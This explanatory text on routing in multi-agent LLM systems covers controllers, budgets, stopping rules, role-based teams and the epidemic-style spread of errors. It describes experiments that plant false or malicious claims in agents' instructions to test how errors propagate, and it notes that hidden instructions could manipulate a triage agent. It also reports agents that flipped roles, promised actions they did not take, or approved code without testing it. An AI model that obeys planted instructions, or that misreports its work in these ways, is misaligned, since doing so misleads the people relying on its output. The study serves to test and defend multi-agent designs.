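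Moonshot also measures critical steps, which are the steps in the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. If the controller takes one step and then starts workers that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, that stage has 11 critical steps rather than 21. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that the later K2.6, with up to 300 workers, needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent in large-scale searches.

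Running more workers at once doesn't guarantee a matching gain in speed. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as controllers and measured the average number of workers running at once and the time saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Workers may be waiting for each other or repeating each other's work.

#### Learning to stay within a budget

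Jin and colleagues trained a controller to weigh accuracy against cost. The controller, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, could answer maths problems itself or consult GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 or o3, three stronger models listed here in rising order of skill and price. The prompt stated whether the budget was low ($0.001 per question), medium ($0.006) or high ($1,000, which was practically no limit). The reward equalled the accuracy of the answer if the cost stayed within the budget, and zero otherwise.

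| System | MATH 500: accuracy | MATH 500: total cost | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 70.8% | – | 3.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 81.6% | $0.19 | 18.8% | $0.04 |
| o3 alone | 93.8% | $5.64 | 84.2% | $2.05 |
| Low budget | 90.0% | $4.65 | 72.5% | $1.98 |
| Medium budget | 94.0% | $6.25 | 79.2% | $2.33 |
| High budget | 95.8% | $5.87 | 86.7% | $2.40 |

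With a high budget, the small controller did slightly better than o3 alone on both MATH 500 and AIME 2025, a harder competition test. With a low budget, it spent about 0.93 cents per question on MATH 500, roughly nine times its nominal limit. On AIME 2025, the low-budget mode cost only 3 percent less than o3 and got far fewer answers right.

The reward may be part of the reason. It is zero for a wrong answer within the cost limit and for a correct answer above it, so overspending carries no penalty on questions that the controller cannot solve within the limit. Subtracting the cost from the reward, instead of cutting off at a limit, would favor lower spending on those questions too.

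Jin and colleagues also saw the choice of worker narrow. In a separate experiment with a fixed budget of 2 cents per question, the controller turned increasingly to o3 during training. This resembles the collapse onto one worker, but relying on o3 was largely sensible because it was the strongest model available. At a budget of 0.1 cents, the controller did not come to depend on o3. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the low-budget prompt forbade outside calls, the controller never tried any, so it could not learn when one would have been worthwhile.

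#### Learning when to stop

As of May 2026, Zhang found no method among the works surveyed that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Runs ended when an outside check accepted the answer or the system reached a fixed number of steps. Some training does affect stopping indirectly. For example, Jin and colleagues' controller ends a run by writing its answer, and its reward depends on the resources it has used by then.

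*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a controller, freezes it, and then trains a small extra module on records of the controller's runs. The module predicts whether further agent calls are worth the delay, based on the progress so far, the agreement among answers and the difficulty of the question.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* makes stopping one of the controller's actions. Each call to worker *j* carries a penalty of λ*c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the price of the call and λ is the weight given to price. Stopping earns a task reward between 0 and 1. A controller that looks one call ahead should continue only if it expects the call to raise the task reward by more than λ*c*ⱼ. Suppose another test of the checkout would raise the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.94. The test is worth running if λ*c*ⱼ is 0.02, but not if it is 0.05.

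This calculation depends on a good estimate of the reward. If the controller wrongly concludes that the lower tax rate has fixed the checkout, it will underestimate the gain from another test and stop too early.

### How often the controller is at fault

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, investigated where centrally controlled systems fail. They ran four systems with GPT-4o as the controller, one each for research reports, coding, web browsing and answering questions from retrieved information. They then examined the failures by hand, attributing planning and routing errors to the controller and tool-use errors to a worker.

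On average, 67.7 percent of failures were attributed to the controller and 32.3 percent to the workers. The controller's share was highest in the question-answering system, at 79.0 percent, because it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Its share was lowest in web browsing, at 63.8 percent, because workers ran into invalid image addresses and unexpected page content. If 67.7 is the plain average of the four systems, the controller's share must have been close to 64 percent in both the research and coding systems.

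These percentages probably overstate how much a better controller would help. Zhu and colleagues note that a controller can often make up for a worker's mistake by rearranging the remaining work, but that this puts more strain on the controller and partly explains its higher share of failures. A run that begins with a worker's bad search result and ends with the controller repeating steps without progress could count as the controller's failure. All four systems had a controller, so the study doesn't show whether the same tasks would have failed less often without one.

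Zhu and colleagues also measured how uncertain a controller was about which worker to choose. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that it picks worker *i*, the entropy of the choice is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when the controller gives one worker all the probability, 1 bit when it splits the probability equally between two workers, and about 2.81 bits when all seven workers in the experiment are equally likely. It measures how uncertain the choice is, so a wrong choice can still have zero entropy, for example when the controller mistakenly treats the tax rate as wrong and, with full certainty, sends the developer agent to change it.

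To describe how entropy changes over a run, the researchers fitted the formula

*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−γ*t*) sin(ω*t* + φ) + β ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

The first term is an oscillation that dies away as the controller identifies what the task needs. The second grows as material accumulates in the controller's context, and β measures how sensitive the controller is to this accumulation. Among six models, β was lowest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.87) and highest for DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.37).

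The fit is weak evidence for this explanation. The formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted over a window of six steps, so a close match is almost guaranteed. The formula also can't hold for long runs, because its logarithm grows without limit. With DeepSeek's β, that term alone would pass the maximum of 2.81 bits before the seventh step.

In a simpler and more informative experiment from the same study, replacing the workers' outputs with correct evidence reduced the size of the oscillation, *A*, from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the controller's uncertainty therefore came from the workers' outputs, which is another reason not to read 67.7 percent as the controller's share of responsibility.

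Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 performed better as a controller with less reasoning. At low rather than high reasoning effort, it used about 69 percent fewer tokens, and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1 to 30.2 percent. They suggest that the model's own long reasoning crowds out its instructions and the workers' reports. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle long contexts better.

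### Routing without a global plan

Some researchers would remove the controller altogether. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that central planning does not suit large open networks, where no agent knows all the others. In their method, BiRouter, each agent does part of the work and then chooses its own successor from the agents it can reach. It gives each candidate a score:

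score = reputation × [α × importance + (1 − α) × continuity]

Importance measures how relevant a candidate is to the original request, and continuity measures how well it fits as the next step. The researchers set α to 0.3, so continuity counts for more. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The agent chooses a successor before writing its message, so it can adapt the message to the recipient. One candidate is always a "Finisher" agent, which ends the task.

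Suppose the developer agent has just changed the checkout code, and all reputations are 1. The tester agent, with an importance of 0.6 and a continuity of 0.9, scores 0.81. The release agent, with 0.7 and 0.3, scores 0.42. An agent that always takes the highest score will choose the tester. But with only these two candidates, softmax gives the release agent a probability of about 40 percent, so an agent that sampled from these probabilities would often pass untested code to the release agent. A fixed graph with no link from the developer to the release agent would prevent this.

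Yang and colleagues tested BiRouter with every agent available and again with each agent able to reach only three others, chosen at random. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell only from 94.1 to 92.0 percent, and on short programming tasks from 91.5 to 89.6 percent. Under the same restriction, two other methods that choose agents during the run did worse on both. When the researchers removed the Finisher and fixed the length at five steps, token use on the maths problems rose from 2.1 to 4.1 million.

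These results support local routing on short tasks. They are weaker evidence about repairs that need a plan covering many steps, and no comparison included a controller that keeps a ledger and revises its plan. BiRouter is also only partly decentralised. Every agent uses the same trained scoring module, and a language model updates the reputations after each task. The agents' knowledge is local only in that each agent sees few possible successors. Each one receives the original request and all earlier messages, so the tester agent could read the customer's two totals for itself.

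In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three small models instead bid for control of each step of a web research task. One can search, one can open pages, and one can find text within a page. All three see the same conversation, and any of them can end the run by giving the final answer.

Agents can also coordinate through a shared store that all of them read and write, with no one assigning work. Anthropic notes that this system keeps running if any one agent stops, whereas the failure of a controller halts everything. But two agents may investigate the same lead, or keep responding to each other's notes without getting closer to an answer. Anthropic therefore recommends an explicit stopping condition, such as a time limit, a set number of rounds without new findings, or an agent that decides when the store contains a good enough answer. With the last option,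 a single agent again makes one of the controller's five decisions.

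## Routing by predefined roles

A team of agents can manage without a controller if their roles already settle who hands work to whom.

### The parts of a role

A job title is only one part of a role. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent its own name, profile, goal, constraints, context and skills. Its product manager can search the web, for example, and its engineer can run code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions.

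Some of these parts route work and others don't. For the tester agent in the checkout repair, they might look like this:

| Part of the role | Tester agent's version | Effect on routing |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | "You are a careful tester" | None directly |
| Instructions | Try orders with and without a discount code | Indirect, through the verdict |
| Tools | A test runner | Limits the work it can do |
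| Permissions | May read the code but not edit it | Makes it send faulty code back |
| Expected input | The customer's report and the code change | Sets when it can start and what it sees |
| Expected output | "Pass" or "fail", with test results | Supplies the field that the next step depends on |
| Place in the order | After development, before release | Sets who works next |

An agent's job title doesn't determine which tasks it receives, but it can affect more than the style of its work. In one test of *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the roles from all the agents' prompts, and the share of generated programs that ran fell from 88 to 58 percent. Without a stated preference for graphical interfaces, the programmer agent wrote command-line programs. The reviewer, no longer told to look carefully for bugs, gave only general feedback. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer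 model may look for bugs without being told to.

When a model chooses among roles, it uses their descriptions to decide which one gets a task. Anthropic explains that the main agent in Claude Code delegates a task to a subagent when the task matches that subagent's description. A tester described as "helps with checkout problems" might therefore receive the customer's report before anyone has changed the code.

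Limits on an agent's tools and permissions are more reliable than instructions because the program running the agent enforces them. An agent may edit code despite being told not to, but it can't if it has no editing tool.

### Three role-playing systems from 2023

MetaGPT, ChatDev and CAMEL made roles a popular way to organise agents. They route work in quite different ways.

#### MetaGPT: documents in a shared pool

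MetaGPT's operating procedures set out who produces what, and in which order. Its five roles work as follows:

1. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, with user stories and a list of requirements.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a design that lists the files, data structures and interfaces and shows how the parts call each other.
3. The project manager divides the design into tasks.
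4. The engineer writes the code, then writes and runs tests for it, with up to three retries if they fail.
5. The quality-assurance engineer writes further test cases.

Agents publish these documents in a shared pool and subscribe to the kinds their roles need. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived. In the routing function *R*(*x*, *h*) = (*a*, *c*), these dependencies determine the next agent *a*, and the subscriptions determine the information *c*. For example, the architect subscribes to the requirements and can ignore most of what the quality-assurance engineer publishes.

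This is a message bus with a required format for each document. Hong and colleagues chose documents over free conversation because a message can change as it passes between agents, as in the game of telephone, and because chatting agents waste messages on small talk.

They also tested the roles by adding them to an engineer agent, but on only two tasks. The engineer alone scored 1 on a four-point scale for whether the software worked, and people had to correct its code 10 times. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4 and reduced the corrections to 2.5 on average, but increased the cost by about half. Since each new role also added a document and more model calls, the improvement may have come from the extra planning, which a single agent could also do.

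#### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

ChatDev's agents talk in pairs. The work consists of five subtasks: design, writing code, completing it, reviewing it and testing it. For each subtask:

1. The program starts an instructor and an assistant, such as a reviewer and a programmer, with prompts that describe their roles, the goal and when to stop.
2. The instructor gives an instruction.
3. The assistant replies with a solution. In the later subtasks, it can first ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing software library.
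4. The two continue until they agree, until two successive modifications leave the code unchanged, or until they have talked for ten rounds.
5. The program extracts the solution for the subtasks that follow.

A fixed rule sets the order of the subtasks, regardless of what the agents say to each other. The roles determine who instructs whom within each conversation.

Qian and colleagues rated the software by multiplying three numbers: the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that ran, and a measure of how closely the code resembled the request. This quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309 when assistants could no longer ask for details first, and to 0.221 when the agents had no roles. Most of the drop without roles came from programs that no longer ran.

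MetaGPT and ChatDev each did better in tests run by their own developers. Hong and colleagues compared the two on seven tasks and gave MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for working software, against 2.25 for ChatDev. Qian and colleagues found that 88 percent of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41 percent of MetaGPT's. The tasks and the scoring differed, so these results don't show whether agents should exchange documents or talk.

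#### CAMEL: one agent instructs another

Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL*, wanted two agents to complete a task without a person steering their conversation. The person supplies only an idea and two roles, for instance a trading bot, a stock trader and a Python programmer. The system then proceeds in four steps:

1. A third agent makes the idea specific, such as a bot that trades on the mood of social media posts.
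2. The stock trader, as the "AI user", gives one instruction.
3. The programmer, as the "AI assistant", replies with a solution and requests the next instruction.
4. The two repeat this exchange until the AI user sends a marker that the task is done.

The agents take turns, and both see the whole conversation. The AI user resembles a central controller with a single worker, because it plans the steps and decides when to stop.

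CAMEL's agents ran on GPT-3.5. When people compared CAMEL's solutions with a single answer from GPT-3.5, they preferred CAMEL's in 76 percent of votes and the single answer in 10 percent. However, GPT-4, a more capable model, had condensed the agents' conversations into final solutions, which may explain some of the preference.

#### What came after them

These systems are now mainly of historical interest, and many of the rules in their prompts address weaknesses of 2023 models. Later researchers made the order of work more flexible. For example, *Think-on-Process* (2024) generates a development process for each task instead of always running ChatDev's chain.

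Current coding agents have kept some of the jobs but dropped most of the simulated company. Willison lists a code reviewer, a test runner and a debugger as useful specialists, which a main agent calls when it needs them. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) describes four arrangements. In the simplest, an agent starts a subagent with a tool call that returns a result. Schmid adds that better models have made more ambitious teams practical, such as pools of long-lived workers and agents that message each other directly.

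### The checkout bug with three roles

A team with a manager, a developer and a tester could repair the online shop's checkout with documents like MetaGPT's:

1. The manager reads the customer's report and writes a work order. It gives the charged total (90 dollars), the correct total (88 dollars) and the customer's explanation, marked as unconfirmed. It also requires that the same goods without a discount code still cost 110 dollars.
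2. The developer, which subscribes to work orders, finds that the code taxes the full price. It corrects the calculation and publishes the change.
3. The tester, which subscribes to work orders and changes, tries both orders.
4. If either total is wrong, the tester publishes a failure report, which goes to the developer. Otherwise it publishes a pass, and the manager approves the release and replies to the customer.

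A poor work order can lead to a wrong fix that passes testing. If it gives the tax rate as the cause and leaves out the order without a discount, the developer may lower the rate, and the tester will pass the change.

Permissions could prevent this mistake. If the developer can edit code but not the shop's settings, it can't lower the tax rate, so it has to look for a fault in the code or report that it can't do the work.

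### Letting the role decide what an agent sees

MetaGPT's agents subscribe to whole kinds of document. *RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a finer selection at each step. It chooses only *c*, the information each agent receives, and leaves the agents and their order unchanged.

All agents share a memory of short records, such as facts, partial plans and tool results. Each time an agent is about to work, the method does the following:

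1. A small trained network sets the agent's budget *B* at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, based on its role, the stage of the task and recent use.
2. A trained scorer estimates the relevance α(*m*) of each record *m* to that role at that stage.
3. A selector looks for the set of records *C* with the highest total relevance that fits the budget:

maximise Σ α(*m*) over the records in *C*, subject to Σ ℓ(*m*) ≤ *B*

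Here ℓ(*m*) is the record's length in tokens. The selector picks records in order of relevance per token until the budget is full, rather than trying every combination. It then checks whether the single most relevant record would have scored higher than all the selected records combined.

Suppose the tester has a budget of 1,024 tokens and four records are available:

| Record | Length | Relevance | Relevance per 100 tokens |
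|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's report | 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shop settings | 150 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Code change | 600 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Log of the developer's attempts | 900 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The selector takes the first three records, which use 950 tokens and have a total relevance of 1.7, after which the log no longer fits. The tester can therefore check the change against the customer's totals without reading about everything the developer tried.

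The scorer learns from records of earlier runs, where an item counts as relevant if it contributed to a success. It could therefore give too low a score to an unusual fact that matters. For example, a rule about manufacturers' coupons might score low because it played no part in past repairs, and then the tester wouldn't receive it.

Liu and colleagues compared ways of selecting records while keeping the agents, prompts and tools the same. They used three tests: HotPotQA, which has questions that combine facts from several documents; ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks; and WebShop, which simulates an online shop.

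| What each agent sees | HotPotQA (F1) | ALFWorld (success) | WebShop (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole memory | 74.6 | 59.1% | 0.565 |
| Records selected by meaning | 79.2 | 64.0% | 0.624 |
| Records selected by role only | 80.5 | 65.9% | 0.640 |
| Full method | 83.6 | 67.3% | 0.653 |

The full method used 35 percent fewer tokens on average than showing every agent the whole memory. But selection by meaning, which ignores roles, achieved more than half of the improvement on each test, and knowing the role added only a little more. The number of roles also made little difference on HotPotQA, where the F1 score stayed between 82.4 and 83.8 with two, three or five roles. None of the tests had agents write software together, so the savings may differ for a team like the one repairing the checkout.

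### The case for roles

Separate permissions are probably the best reason to have separate roles. The triage agent reads text from strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in it, and it doesn't need access to the live shop. If only the release agent has that access, a manipulated triage agent can't change the shop by itself, although it can still write a misleading diagnosis. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) mostly argues for fewer subagents, but counts separate permissions among their strengths, along with checking work and working in parallel.

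Roles are also reusable. Li and colleagues wrote two prompt templates with blanks for the roles and the task. They filled the blanks with 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pair of roles, which gave 25,000 conversations. A company could likewise write one test-runner role and use it in many projects.

The documents that pass between roles can have required fields, so ordinary code can reject a work order with no expected total. In a free conversation, the manager might forget to mention the total and nobody would notice. But the code checks only that the fields are filled in, so a work order that wrongly gives the tax rate as the cause of the fault would still pass.

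### Where roles fail

Some work fits no role. In the team with restricted permissions, no agent can edit the shop's settings, so none could correct the tax rate if it were wrong. The developer might report the problem to the manager or, worse, write code that works around the wrong rate. A designer can add a role for settings, but the next unexpected job may need another, so it is often simpler to send any work that fits no role to a person by default.

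Agents also step outside their roles. In CAMEL, the assistant sometimes started giving instructions, and the AI user followed them. Li and colleagues put "Never flip roles!" in the prompts and had the program end the conversation if the assistant gave an instruction anyway. They also saw assistants that repeated their instructions back, promised to act but didn't, or kept exchanging thanks and goodbyes with the AI user, so the program also stopped after three rounds without an instruction or after 40 messages. Permissions only partly prevent agents from stepping outside their roles, because a tester that can't edit the settings can still tell a developer with broader permissions to lower the tax rate.

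An agent in the tester role may write a convincing approval after only reading the code, even if it was told to be careful. The first versions of MetaGPT missed errors in review for a similar reason, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer agent run the code. This raised the share of problems solved by 4.2 percentage points on one set of programming tasks and 5.4 on another.

A real test may still check too little. In ChatDev, the share of programs that ran rose from 74 percent after the code was complete to 81 percent after review and 88 percent after testing. Over the same steps, the share without unfinished placeholders fell from 62.5 to 56 percent. A tester that only starts the program would also pass a checkout program that calculates tax on the wrong amount. Later agents may then trust the faulty code more because the tester approved it.

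Finally, each handoff can lose context. ChatDev passes on the solution from each phase but not the conversation behind it, to avoid overloading the agents. Any point the agents discussed but left out of the solution is lost. CAMEL avoids this loss by showing both agents the whole conversation, but the number of tokens they process then grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

### Folding roles into one agent

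A single agent that does all the jobs has no handoffs between roles. Anthropic now recommends this in many cases, with skills supplying the specialist knowledge. *Building agents with Skills* defines a skill as an organised collection of files with instructions, scripts and other expertise that an agent can load and apply. The checkout agent could load a testing skill when it is time to test and still have the customer's report in its context.

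Anthropic says that in comparisons across several companies' systems, one agent with skills frequently produced better work than either a team of subagents or a single agent with one very long prompt. It was also often cheaper and faster. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents for customer service, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

Anthropic says many such designs copy a company's organisation chart because each department builds its own agent. According to Cornelißen's summary in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), details are then lost at handoffs, departments build overlapping agents, and their rules pile up in a shared prompt until they contradict each other. Each department also measures only its own part, so nobody measures the final result. One customer, which Anthropic doesn't name, reported roughly double the speed after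 changing to a single agent.

*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2026) presents OpenHands-Versa, a single agent that can write code and browse the web, including images. It beat specialised agents by 9.1 percentage points on both SWE-Bench Multimodal, a test of software repair, and The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and by 1.3 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants. The researchers conclude that specialised agents have no practical benefit in these domains, and that teams of them don't do well outside the work they were designed for. However, the lead on GAIA is small, and the systems compared differed in more than how specialised they were.

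#### Turning roles into skills

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, works out when a team can become one agent. Each agent's job becomes a skill with a description, instructions and possibly a tool. The former handoffs become instructions about the format in which one skill leaves its results for the next. The conversion preserves the team's behaviour only under three conditions:

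- The agents' work can run in sequence without losing information.
- All agents rely on the same shared history, with no private information.
- All agents use the same model.

A chain of roles can meet these conditions, as can a writer agent and a critic agent that take turns, but a debate can't, and neither can several agents that must answer independently.

Li converted three small teams of agents, each running on GPT-4o-mini, into single agents that did all the steps in one model call. Token use fell by 54 percent on average and running time by about half. Accuracy fell from 94 to 92 percent on school-level maths and rose from 84 to 88 percent on HotPotQA. Both versions scored 100 percent on the programming test, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so a checkout that calculated tax wrongly would have passed. The experiment supports merging the roles in maths and question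 answering, but it gives little reason to think that a single agent can replace a separate code reviewer.

Folding also leaves a routing problem, because the agent must now choose the right skill. In tests with 5 to 200 skills, Li found that accuracy stayed high up to a certain number of skills and then dropped sharply, especially when skills resembled each other. It helped to choose a category first and then a skill within it. Gillespie and Perry found a similar decline in a workplace assistant, whose language-model router did worse as the number of agents grew.

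#### When separate agents still help

Anthropic would keep subagents in three situations: when a single agent's work gets measurably worse because its context has filled up; when several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards; and when the agent struggles to choose the right tools or has conflicting instructions.

Two of these reasons concern the agent's context, not its expertise. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of adding a feature to a large program. Side tasks, such as tracing how another part of the program logs users in, fill the main agent's context with material it doesn't need later. Willison likewise thinks subagents are useful mainly because they keep the main agent's context free, and that the main agent can review its own work if it has enough tokens left.

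In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegates to subagents, on tasks that required building whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. Some tasks gave the agent a working reference program to imitate, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, one sentence telling the agent to examine that program first could also produce most of the gain. The gain was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked more of its own work. Even without subagents, an agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress in long runs than one that kept its old conversation.

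These were parallel helpers, not agents with fixed job titles, but the result suggests asking what each role in a team is for. In the checkout repair, one agent could probably do both triage and development, since both need the customer's totals and the code. A separate tester is useful if it starts from the customer's report without seeing the developer's reasoning, because it is less likely to repeat the developer's mistake. Release should stay separate because an agent that holds every tool can put its own untested change into the live shop, unless the program swaps its tools with each assignment, as ArcticSwarm does with its workers.

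## How one agent's error reaches the others

An agent that works from another agent's output can adopt that agent's mistakes and pass them on. In the checkout repair, the triage agent could pass the customer's wrong explanation to the developer and tester agents.

Xie and colleagues call this adoption. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, implies it or depends on it being true. A developer agent that lowers the tax rate has adopted the customer's explanation, even without repeating it, but an agent that mentions the explanation only to reject it has not adopted it.

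### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim through a team as if it were an infection. For each agent *i*, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the agent holds the claim in round *t*. Two rates determine how this probability changes:

- The adoption rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round.
- The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks outside evidence.

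The probability for the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) *f*ᵢ(*t*)

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − Π (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))

The product Π runs over all agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term in the upper line is the chance that agent *i* already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads.

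Suppose the developer agent reads messages from the triage and tester agents, both of which state with certainty that the tax rate is too high. With β = 0.4, the developer agent adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the other two repeat it in the next round and δ is 0.2, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.74.

The formula treats the two messages as independent attempts to persuade the developer agent. But the triage and tester agents may run on the same model and have read the same report, so if the developer agent rejects one message, it may well reject the other for the same reason. The true figure could therefore be lower than 0.64.

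While hardly any agent holds the claim, the equation is almost linear, and each round multiplies the probabilities by a factor that settles at 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). The claim therefore grows at first if

βρ(*A*) > δ

Here *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In the long run, the number of possible routes for a message grows by this factor each time an agent forwards it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity. Pereira (2025) explains in *Epidemics models in Networks* that the largest eigenvalue measures the average amplification of infections early in an outbreak.

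### Five agents in a star, a mesh and a chain

In a mesh of five agents, each agent can forward a message to four others, so every forwarding multiplies the number of routes by 4 and ρ is 4. In a two-way star, the hub can forward to four workers, but each worker can forward only to the hub. Two consecutive forwardings multiply the number of routes by 4, which is equivalent to doubling them each time, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, no agent is left to forward to after four forwardings, so ρ is 0.

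| Topology, five agents | ρ(*A*) | The claim grows at first if | Growth per round with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | Never | × 0.5 |
| Two-way star | 2 | β > δ/2 | × 0.9 |
| Mesh | 4 | β > δ/4 | × 1.3 |

At these rates, a false claim would gradually disappear if the same five agents were connected in a star, but spread if they were connected in a mesh. The difference in ρ grows with team size, because ρ is √(*n* − 1) for a star of *n* agents and *n* − 1 for a mesh. With 17 agents, ρ is 4 for a star and 16 for a mesh.

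The zero for the chain describes only what happens in the long run. In the extreme case where β = 1 and δ = 1, every reader adopts the claim and every agent forgets it one round later. The claim passes through all five agents in turn and then disappears, but by then the fifth may already have released the wrong fix. If each of the four handoffs passes the claim on with a probability of 0.9 and each agent works only once, the last agent receives it about 66 percent of the time.

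Mathematicians who study epidemics know this effect. Drysdale and Johnson (2024), in *The Connection between Non-normality and Trophic Coherence in Directed Graphs*, show that an epidemic or rumour can reach most of a network with neat one-way layers before it dies out, but needs loops to sustain itself. *What R0 Deletes* (2026) gives a small example with a reproduction number of 0.6, in which one infection still leads to 2.6 in the next generation before the numbers fall.

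Xie and colleagues built their layered graph as a one-way chain in which each agent sends only to the next, so its ρ is exactly 0. They also tested a version that included each return link with a probability of 30 percent. A single return link raises ρ from 0 to 1, and all four raise it to about 1.73. In the checkout repair, a link that sends failed tests back to the developer agent would also raise ρ. But removing that link would hardly make the repair safer, because it also carries the tester agent's corrections.

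For a workflow that ends after a fixed number of steps, it makes more sense to add up the routes an error can take before the end. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each call to an agent as a separate point in a one-way graph, so two rounds of feedback add two stretches to the chain. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input changes, multiply these responses along every route and add the results. The method needs no long-run threshold. When it ranked set-ups by how strongly they would react to an error, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a method that related the initial error directly to the final output. It predicted the size of the reactions only slightly better than simpler methods did.

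### How well the epidemic model fits

Xie and colleagues first fitted their model to the calibration runs in which five agents passed on a random codeword. The predicted share of agents with the codeword was typically within 3 to 10 percentage points of the observed share. But they fitted each curve to only four points and could adjust both β and δ. They also started every agent at the same average probability, so the fit doesn't test whether the model predicts how an error spreads from a particular agent. The codeword was neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to correct it.

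A later fit used runs of six frameworks in which the researchers had planted malicious claims, and its typical gap was about 17 percentage points. The recovery rate was 0.02 or less in all six, so agents almost never dropped a claim they had adopted. With so little recovery, βρ(*A*) > δ holds for any team with a loop unless β is tiny. It never holds for a one-way chain, yet the claim reached the final output in 96 percent of runs in LangChain and 94 percent in MetaGPT, both of which are chains. For these systems, the condition mainly shows whether the links contain a loop, which is a poor guide to whether the final output will be wrong. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ(*A*)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated measure of risk.

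### An error planted in six frameworks

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an ordinary mistake in the instructions of the agent that first received work. The mistake was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They recorded which agents used the notice in their output.

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
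| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the error spread one step at a time as each role received the previous role's work. In the stars, the share of agents with the error jumped once the hub had adopted it and sent it to the workers, and in LangGraph that share was high by the second step. In the meshes, where every agent reads the shared conversation, nearly all agents had the error before the third step.

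The error spread faster in the meshes partly because those teams were smaller. An agent counts as having adopted the error only when it produces output that uses it, so a team of three needs fewer messages than a team of four to reach 100 percent. The topology clearly affected the pattern of the spread but made little difference to the final result. The differences in timing are harder to interpret because the teams were not all the same size.

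All six teams had a reviewer or an agent with a similar role, but this didn't reliably stop the error, probably because the reviewers worked from what the team had already produced. Such a reviewer can notice that two documents contradict each other, but if every document names the same outdated data source, there is no contradiction to reveal the error.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily everyday errors spread. Language models are trained to follow their instructions, so an agent is more likely to accept a false notice in its instructions than the same sentence in a customer's report. The experiment shows how far an error can spread once the entry agent accepts it, but not how often an agent will accept one.

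### Errors in the hub and in a worker

In the two star-shaped frameworks, Xie and colleagues also compared an error planted in the hub with one planted in a worker. The hub's error spread completely in both frameworks, while the worker's reached only 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI.

It is unclear what the two worker percentages count. The teams had four agents, so one worker that adopted the error without passing it on would already be 25 percent of the team. The figures must therefore leave out that worker, count something other than agents, or include many runs in which the worker ignored the error or never got a turn. The contrast with the hub is large under any of these readings.

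Suppose a team has one hub and four workers, and an error is equally likely to start at any of the five. The average spread is then

LangGraph: (100 + 4 × 9.7) / 5 ≈ 28 percent

CrewAI: (100 + 4 × 15.9) / 5 ≈ 33 percent

In LangGraph, the hub would account for 72 percent of the expected spread even though only one error in five starts there. The calculation assumes that a fourth worker would behave like the three tested, that the hub and worker percentages measure the same thing, and that natural errors spread like planted ones.

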